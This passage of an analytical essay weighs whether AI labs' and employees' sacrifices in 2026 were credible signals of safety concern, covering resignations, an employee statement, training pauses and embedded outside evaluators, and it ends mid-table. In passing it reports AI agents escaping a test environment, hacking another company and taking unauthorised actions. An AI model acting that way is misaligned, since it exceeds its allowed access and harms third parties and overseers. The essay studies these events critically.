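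Kokotajlo refused, giving up equity that he estimated was probably at least 85% of what his family would otherwise have owned. For comparison, the Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost in 2026 was worth about 0.7% of its annual revenue. Kokotajlo wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, although he did not yet know what he would say, was nervous about media attention and was unsure whether the sacrifice was worth it. A grudge is a possible but unlikely motive, because few people would give up most of their wealth over one.

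Kokotajlo seems to have kept his shares in the end. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that in May 2024, after Vox published Piper's report, Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it. Altman promised that people would keep their vested equity whether or not they signed, and offered to fix the agreements former staff had already signed. This does not weaken Kokotajlo's refusal as a signal, because the signal depends, as with the first Claude model, on the cost expected at the time of the decision, and he expected to lose the money.

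It is less clear how far Kokotajlo caused the change. Altman said OpenAI had already been revising its exit paperwork for about a month. But he explained the new terms publicly only after Piper's report, which mentioned Kokotajlo's decision, so the publicity probably at least sped up the change.

The old terms had also made OpenAI harder to judge. If former employees risk their savings by speaking, their silence doesn't show that they have no complaints. A lab can easily fix this by freeing them to talk. This meets Spence's condition fairly well, because a careless lab has much more to fear from what they might say than a careful one.

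In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024), 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked all the leading labs to make this change. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. The Hill reported that six of the 13 withheld their names.

### Leike and Coxon

Jan Leike left OpenAI in the same month as the dispute over its exit agreements. He complained about computing power and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He later joined Anthropic, so he gave up his team but not a career at a leading lab. His choice of employer may be more informative than what he lost, since he had worked at OpenAI and preferred a rival.

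Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 reflected worse on Anthropic, because he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and criticised both. He had spent three years researching how to train models, the last four months of them on Anthropic's pretraining team. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Axios doesn't give their value, but they would have vested around November, when Anthropic listed on the stock market. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, which makes his warning slightly more credible, because the slowdown he wanted could reduce that equity's value.

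Coxon wrote in a long post on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He urged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports his suggestion that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models, though Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not said what people should do about the danger.

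The reactions came within days. (Nolan dates the post to Monday, but Forlini and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) both give Tuesday.)

| September 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday 6 | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes |
| Tuesday 8 | Coxon announced his resignation |
| Wednesday 9 | By morning, two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, had backed him. Coxon told Axios about his shares |
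| Thursday 10 | The post passed 150 million views. By then Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence |
| By Wednesday 16 | Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports |

This sequence does not show that Coxon changed the chief executives' minds. Pachocki had written two days before him, and in July more than a thousand lab employees had called for tools to slow AI development.

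The shares also cannot explain most of the attention, because Coxon's post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported that Coxon had given them up. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Leike's similar post in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about 1 million views in two days. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres had since made people more willing to listen. He adds that a claim can spread because people keep seeing others repeat it, whether or not it is true. The number of people who saw Coxon's warning is therefore weak evidence of how credible it was.

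The replies from Coxon's former colleagues are better evidence, because his main claim was that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and current employees could confirm this from their own experience. Hubinger put the chance of this above 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent systems under control. Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

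Hubinger and Marks gave outsiders something close to the private opinions that counted for most in the solar experiments, though they knew the public was listening. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics see such warnings as hype, meant to raise the labs' valuations and invite rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. That explanation fits general talk of powerful AI better than it fits Hubinger's remark, because a company about to sell shares gains little from a senior researcher saying that it has no plan for its main safety problem.

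Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was afraid, but weaker evidence that Anthropic was careless. He had been there for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what the race would push it to do later.

### Robinson, Bengio and the case for staying

David Robinson was better placed to judge how a lab behaves. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay on 3 October 2026, he said he had resigned because the company's culture was "broken" and AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough". He wanted them to work as rigorously as nuclear plants do.

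Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports Robinson's main argument, that OpenAI's approach of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". He warned that the failures were growing as models became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. After so long at the company, Robinson had probably earned most of his shares, so leaving may have cost him less than it cost Coxon. But he was describing work he had done himself, which matters more here than what he gave up.

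Five days later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to leave too in an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

If they take his advice, the labs will be left with the employees who worry least. Somebody has to write the safety reports, object when a test is too weak and argue for computing power in budget meetings. OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently found it harder to get computing power once Ilya Sutskever was no longer there to ask for it. This objection applies much more to Robinson than to Coxon, whose job was to help make models more capable, not to check them.

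Staying achieves little without power, though, and Leike's presence did not get the team its compute. An employee whose objections change nothing may do more good by leaving and explaining why, especially if outsiders would take their staying as a sign that all is well.

Employees have the most power when many of them act together, as they did to bring Altman back to OpenAI and to get Google out of Project Maven. Safety researchers who leave one at a time give up that power, so Bengio's advice is strongest for people who have little influence inside their lab or whose work mainly speeds up the race.

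### What a signature costs

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

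akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 withheld their names:

| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| Total | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

The total soon reached 1,324, as Willison noted, but most employees did not sign. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* relays an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

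Signing carried little risk for employees at the two labs with the most signatories, because their leaders agreed with the statement. Amodei and Pachocki both signed. Both companies endorsed the statement after it appeared, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The wording also made it easy to sign. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, signed even though he thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good if done carelessly. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause". Nate Soares, a longtime advocate of stopping the race, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz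 thought stronger wording would have lost too many signatures. He is probably right, but the softer wording means outsiders can learn little from a signature about how much of a slowdown the person would accept.

Anonymity weakens the signal further. People who sign anonymously risk nothing, so their signatures aren't evidence of what they would be willing to lose. But they also can't gain credit with managers or the public, which removes one reason to sign insincerely. The number of signatories is still useful as long as they are real employees, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) describes them as verified.

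When staff sign anonymously, the main loss is the effect on colleagues. In Henrich's theory, people learn most readily from those they respect. An engineer who sees an admired team leader's name on the list may reconsider the danger, but an anonymous signature is unlikely to have that effect.

Google's employees were the most likely to sign anonymously, which could mean that some feared their employer's reaction. Such fear can't be the whole explanation, because nearly a quarter of Anthropic's signatories also hid their names, even though their chief executive had signed. Some people may not want strangers to find them.

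Several signatories wanted to show how widely their view was shared, which does not require sacrifice. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various labs, and in both China and the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. For this purpose, the number of people who sign matters more than what each gives up. A manager at Anthropic who assumed that OpenAI's researchers would fight any slowdown has some reason to reconsider after seeing 330 of them sign, even if they gave up nothing by signing.

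Coxon, Leike and Robinson all signed under their own names. Coxon and Robinson had resigned within ten weeks, so a few people went from the easy step of signing to the harder one of resigning. But 867 people signed by name on the first day, and there is no sign that many of them resigned.

### Recruits who explain their choice

Staff might also spread a practice by telling the companies they turn down why they did so. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they rejected that this was the reason. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

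The main obstacle to spreading restraint is that a lab loses sales by adopting it. If recruits prefer labs with a certain safety practice, a lab that copies the practice would instead find it easier to hire, even if its managers don't believe in the danger.

Turning down a good job can be expensive, but people can easily misstate their reason for doing it. Someone who chose Anthropic for the pay can tell OpenAI that the safety policy decided it, particularly if Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has just asked them to. Amodei has now published that request, and rivals who know about it should give such explanations less weight.

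A rival also has most reason to copy the practices that candidates can see from outside. It may publish a safety framework without changing its computing budget. A lab can abandon the practice that attracted people once they have taken the job. Anthropic's original scaling policy helped it recruit, for instance, but the company later dropped the policy's promise to pause.

Amodei gives no figures for his claim and does not name the practices or companies involved. Some evidence from outside Anthropic's management fits it, such as Leike's move from OpenAI and the safety framework that OpenAI published soon after Anthropic's, but OpenAI had other reasons to write one. Rivals' recruiters could confirm the claim, because they know what candidates told them and whether anybody acted on it. A rival's internal message proposing a safety practice because candidates kept asking about it would be stronger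 evidence than Anthropic's assurances.

### Giving away shares but keeping control

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Fortune reported in October 2026 that they can do so without losing control of the company. Through a joint company, they hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most board members, whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days.

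The pledge would cost the founders personally, which makes it easier to interpret than a sacrifice by the company. If a founder owned shares worth $10 billion (an invented figure) and racing ahead would double their value, the founder would gain $10 billion without the pledge but only $2 billion with it. The smaller gain should weaken the temptation to put money before safety.

The pledge does not remove the temptation, since $2 billion is still a great deal of money. A founder who cares about the causes that will receive the other $8 billion also has a generous reason to want the shares to rise. The pledge is even weaker evidence about ambition, because someone who mainly wanted to decide how the world's most powerful technology develops could happily give up 80% of the money and keep all their votes.

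Founders who keep voting control may benefit safety, because they can more easily hold back a profitable model when other shareholders object. But they could also refuse to hold it back, so outsiders have to trust the founders' judgment as well as their generosity.

The 80% is still a promise, and the founders will bear most of its cost only when they hand over the shares. US rules require directors and senior officers of listed companies to report gifts of their shares, so outsiders should be able to check at least some of the transfers. Stronger evidence that the example is spreading would be founders of rival labs making similar pledges, or Anthropic employees giving away large parts of their shares after seeing the founders do it.

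## The training delays of autumn 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of four leading AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in which he warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

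They gave up almost nothing by agreeing. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, in effect dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks did not support a slowdown, but he was right to ask for action as evidence.

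### What the labs held back

Both labs had already paused some work by then, and both held back more before the end of the year:

| When (2026) | Lab | What it held back | Stated reason | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July and August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run for longer | A security incident, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking | Partly on 7 August, more fully on 18 August |
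| Before September | Anthropic | Some training, and new product features | Unauthorised actions by Claude | By 1 September |
| 20 September, for 11 days | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Another security incident | 25 September |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind it | 30 November |

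Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause partly to the July incident in which the company's AI agents attacked another company. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might cross the highest threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development at that threshold, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

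OpenAI therefore did at least part of what Anthropic had promised in 2023 but never had to do. But the pause was narrow, as some training of Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, at most five weeks after it identified the danger. When it announced the pause, it also said it would revise the framework.

Anthropic at first saw no need for such a pause, saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training too. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and assigned pretraining researchers to build safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria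 before returning to its previous work. According to Fortune (2026), the engineers began moving in April, which means that much of this shift came before the summer's alarm.

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", was different because, he said, nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted time to protect the next model's weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). If progress was not good enough by January, Anthropic would wait longer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

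Anthropic also promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) mentions two other restrictions from the essay. Anthropic had held back the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and it had limited its own staff's use of one model until it had done more tests.

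OpenAI also gave up, or at least postponed, the rewards of going public. In an interview released on 12 September, Altman said the company would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company.

### The price of six weeks

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab leads by three months, the delay uses up nearly half of its lead.

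A rough estimate in terms of ability is possible too. METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. Six weeks is about 1.38 months, so a rival that keeps working while Anthropic stands still would multiply its time horizon by

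2^(1.38 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.30

That is a gain of about 30%. A rival whose best model could manage 20-hour tasks would reach 26 hours.

This assumes that the rival improves at the field's average pace and that METR's tasks, which are largely about software, are a fair measure of ability. It also assumes that Anthropic makes no progress for six weeks, which is certainly wrong. Rojas reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If that research makes up half the delay, the rival gains three weeks, or about 14%.

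The loss also depends on what rivals do. Anthropic would lose the full 30% only to a lab that never paused. OpenAI paused twice, for a total of 25 days. If those pauses had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, Anthropic's six weeks would have set it back only 17 days relative to OpenAI, a loss of about 11%. The pauses did not stop everything, so the true figure is higher, but OpenAI's troubles must have made it easier for Anthropic to wait.

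The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay had a much smaller effect than 30%. In its model's median estimate, putting off pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though the group suspects this estimate is slightly too low. At METR's pace, task length grows by about 2% in three days.

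The two estimates measure different things. Anthropic's next big model, and the sales it brings, could arrive six weeks late even if research continues almost as fast as before. So the delay may have been fairly expensive for Anthropic without slowing the technology much.

In the same analysis, the 14-day wait matters more than the longer delay, provided Anthropic keeps it up. A late pretraining run happens once, and researchers can work on other things in the meantime. A waiting period comes round again with every new model, and it slows the process by which AI helps to build better AI. These are the group's median estimates for two milestones:

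| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row generously assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Both rows are very uncertain, but they suggest that the measure that got less attention could slow AI more. It is also easier to abandon, because Anthropic calls it an experiment and outsiders cannot see which model its researchers are using.

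Neither lab has said how much money its delays cost. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave one figure, an estimate that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is an installment cost in Quek's sense, which OpenAI will continue to incur long after the pause if it keeps the monitoring.

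Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after it announced the delay. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Investors may also have thought that a more careful Anthropic was less likely to suffer a disaster or provoke a ban. If share prices reliably rise after such announcements, labs that are indifferent to safety will start to make them too.

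### Reasons to stop that have nothing to do with conviction

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of its beliefs. A company whose software has just attacked another company has to find out how it happened, and would risk lawsuits and government action if it carried on. A lab indifferent to safety would probably have paused too, at least for a few days. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, and the evidence about Astra gives it a second reason to pause. That reason would be more convincing if Astra's release had been delayed by more than a few weeks.

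OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A lab short of computing power loses less by pausing, because it may be able to use some of the idle chips to serve paying customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, and the shortage was reported after its first pause had ended. But OpenAI may have lost less from the second pause than it appears.

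The postponed listing is similarly hard to interpret. Staff and investors who hoped to sell shares had to wait, and OpenAI gave up a chance to raise a great deal of money (Anthropic raised $81 billion two months later). But OpenAI can still list in a later year. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by late September the company had acknowledged dozens of cases in which its agents took unauthorised actions online. That would be an awkward time for any company to invite scrutiny from stock market investors.

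Of the training delays, Anthropic's in November comes closest to a credibility-enhancing display, because a lab that thought its safeguards were already adequate would have had little reason to wait. No incident or law forced the delay. If Amodei's account is accurate, the company gave up time in a close race only because its own standard had risen.

Anthropic may have had other motives, however, because it badly needed to reassure its former allies about safety. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

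In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### Was there anything to delay?

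A reader called Archimedes, responding to the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), asked whether the pause was safety-washing. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway, in which case the "delay" would be a normal gap between two large runs.

The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had recent models to improve, and it has said that other research continued. Amodei did say that pretraining had been due to start in November, which is more specific than a general promise to go slower, but nobody outside the company had seen that schedule.

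Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. This is partly convincing, because a company cannot hide from its own pretraining team whether pretraining has stopped, and employees of both labs had shown that autumn that they would speak out. But few people would think a gap that was partly genuine and partly convenient was worth losing a job over.

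The transfer of staff may be better evidence than the delay. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was taking several costly steps at once, including the transfer. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in July, based on an estimate that the 533 who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were about a tenth of its staff. The more than 100 people transferred are a small part of that total but presumably a much larger part of the teams that build models. Their colleagues know whether they have actually moved, what they are working on and whether their managers let them stay there when a launch is near.

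Late disclosure makes both labs harder to believe. OpenAI announced the full extent of its first pause, which lasted two weeks, only after it had ended. Anthropic disclosed its delay on the last day of the month in which pretraining should have started, 11 days after the company listed on the stock market. Amodei described the decision as recent, so it is unclear whether Anthropic made it before selling the shares. If it did, buyers would probably have wanted to know about the delay, which he considers very substantial. However, a lab that wanted a delay mainly for publicity would presumably have announced it before the sale.

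Records of how Anthropic used its chips between November and January would largely settle whether the delay was a real sacrifice. It was if the chips meant for pretraining went to safety experiments, but if they went to larger reinforcement-learning runs, Anthropic mostly changed the order of its work. An internal schedule from before the decision would also help, because it would show whether a run had been ready to start. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could check both the records and the schedule without publishing commercial secrets.

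Events in January should also be informative. Anthropic set exit criteria for the teams it reassigned earlier in the year, and it could publish similar ones for the pretraining run. If it then missed a criterion and waited another month, that would be stronger evidence than the original delay, because Anthropic would lose more time after already receiving most of the credit. Starting on time would prove little either way, since the safety work might have gone well.

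### Capture, China and six weeks against many years

The delays do not disprove Sacks' suspicion of regulatory capture. A lab might willingly accept a six-week delay to get a law that would burden its smaller competitors for years. The labs also had a political reason to sound responsible. The September endorsements came less than two months before the midterm elections, while Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

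The contents of the law Amodei wants are better evidence than the delay. He wants government agencies, or testers they license, to examine frontier models, and the government to be able to block dangerous ones. Rules like these are easier to meet for a company with $81 billion of new money than for a start-up. But he also opposes a federal law that stops states from going further, and he doesn't want compliance to protect labs from being sued. A company that only wanted protection would ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise quite critical of the essay, strongly agrees with Amodei on both.

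On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that labs must share such rules so that cautious ones are not left behind, and cites its September pause, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". The proposal does not yet require OpenAI to give anything up, because it does not state where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it or what would happen to a lab that did not.

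Sacks and others also objected that if American labs slow down, Chinese ones will catch up. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China seemed to be having a similar change of heart. Amodei largely accepts the objection. In his September essay he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that slowing down further would create a serious risk to national security. In November he estimated that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it, assuming that every American lab waited and no Chinese lab did. A delay by one lab uses up less, because its American rivals keep going.

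The AI Futures Project draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so the two countries would have to agree to slow down together. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it had to.

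Here the pause would be a costly signal to a foreign government, and Anthropic's delay is poorly suited to that purpose. The Chinese government could easily mistake a six-week delay at one company for a technical matter, and a delay much shorter than America's lead gives up little that China would value. A pause long enough to convince China might also let it catch up. The AI Futures Project accepts that risk because it thinks the alternative is worse, so its disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how hard it will be to make very powerful AI safe. He believes the risks can be very small with the right choices. If he is right, a series of short delays may be enough, but six weeks would make little difference if the problem takes many years to solve.

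Amodei also rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. RogerDearnaley defends this position with illustrative numbers. Suppose a lab thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the lab builds advanced systems first, and a 60% chance if anybody else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, even though a 20% chance of disaster is frightening. The lab would rationally ask everyone to slow down together while refusing to stop by itself.

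The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the 80%. Every lab is inclined to think it would do better than its rivals. If they all reason this way, each keeps going and can sincerely say it wishes the others would stop. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic leads other labs towards good practice by example. Amodei concedes that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to copy both its safety practices and its speed, which is a bad trade if the practices are inadequate.

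### Did Google, Meta or SpaceX follow?

By early December 2026, none of the three was known to have paused or delayed training for safety reasons. Hassabis and Musk had both endorsed Amodei's September essay, which was a real change of position for Musk, but neither took comparable action. Meta's chief executive was not among the four who spoke up that Saturday. Rojas observes that Google kept updating its models frequently.

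Labs sometimes postpone models because the results are disappointing or a data centre isn't ready, so a delay alone doesn't show restraint. A delay at Google, Meta or SpaceX would be evidence that the practice had spread only if the company named the safety work it had to finish first. The evidence would be stronger if the model was otherwise ready to train or sell. By that standard, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a claim to have slowed down.

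It is less clear that either OpenAI or Anthropic influenced the other, and they were probably responding mostly to the same events. Anthropic did announce a pause after earlier calling one unnecessary, but Claude's unauthorised actions had given it separate reasons, and it had begun moving engineers in April, long before OpenAI stopped anything. At a staff meeting held before Amodei published his first essay, Altman had already raised the idea of a coordinated pause with rivals.

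*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, helps explain why agreement came more easily than action. In the model, two competing labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning has reason to be suspicious, because the sender would benefit if the receiver slowed down. If the sender discloses only its most alarming evidence, the receiver may trust it even less.

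In the model, a warning is most credible when the receiver is close to being able to verify it. That condition held unusually well in September, because all the major labs had reported security incidents of their own over the summer. Their leaders already had evidence that AI agents could misbehave, so they could believe Amodei's warning without any sacrifice on his part.

But the model also contains what its abstract calls a "hysteresis trap". Each lab sets its risk threshold for acting too high because it fears losing its place in the race, so even a compelling warning fails to produce coordinated action. This fits the autumn of 2026 rather well. Four lab heads agreed about the danger in a single day, but only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both already paused some training, then held back more.

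Anthropic's November delay is a better signal of sincerity than OpenAI's pauses because no incident prompted it, but this also leaves rivals with nothing to verify. OpenAI published a technical report on its September incident, and an engineer at Google could read it and look for the same weakness in Google's systems. That engineer could learn from Anthropic's delay only that the company's managers thought their security and alignment should be better. To change a rival's plans, Anthropic would probably have to show what it found lacking, in enough detail for the rival to test its own models for the same fault.

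Google, Meta and SpaceX have had only days to respond to the November announcement, so their silence about it means little yet. But they have had since August to respond to OpenAI's first pause.

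## Outside evaluators inside the labs

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as employees. Letting them in is a sacrifice, and the evaluators could also show outsiders whether a lab's other sacrifices, such as Anthropic's delay to pretraining, are real.

Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such testing misses problems that arise much earlier in development, such as the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. Testing only the model also cannot reveal the many risks that depend on a lab's procedures, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place it uses a model.

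### What a lab risks by letting people in

Evaluators see things a lab would never publish, including details of its computing power and training methods that rivals would want. METR has agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a careless remark by one of its staff could pass a secret to a direct competitor. To prevent this, METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers working on them, who refer to the models by code names (METR, 2026).

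Evaluators also give hackers another target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

The other risk is published criticism, which, like the testimony of former employees, threatens a careless lab far more than a careful one. Granting access is therefore harder to fake as a sign of care than delaying a release, which costs both kinds of lab about the same in lost sales. But this is true only if the terms of access let evaluators find problems and tell the public about them.

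### Six people at Anthropic

In September Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) gave the details. Six people from METR received company equipment and desks, and Anthropic says they can use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can.

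Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the redactions cover certain sensitive findings, but for its first large assessment, METR reported that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader.

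Even so, these terms were much better for METR than its earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document, and Anthropic could have blocked the review altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, but when a lab has a veto, readers of a favourable review can't know whether the lab has suppressed a worse one.

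METR's staff had begun work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's promise, so less of the promise was new than it seemed. But a lab that granted access mainly for publicity would be unlikely to wait a month to mention it.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised the same "employee-like" access in September. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The terms are narrower than Anthropic's:

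| Evaluator | What it may examine | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
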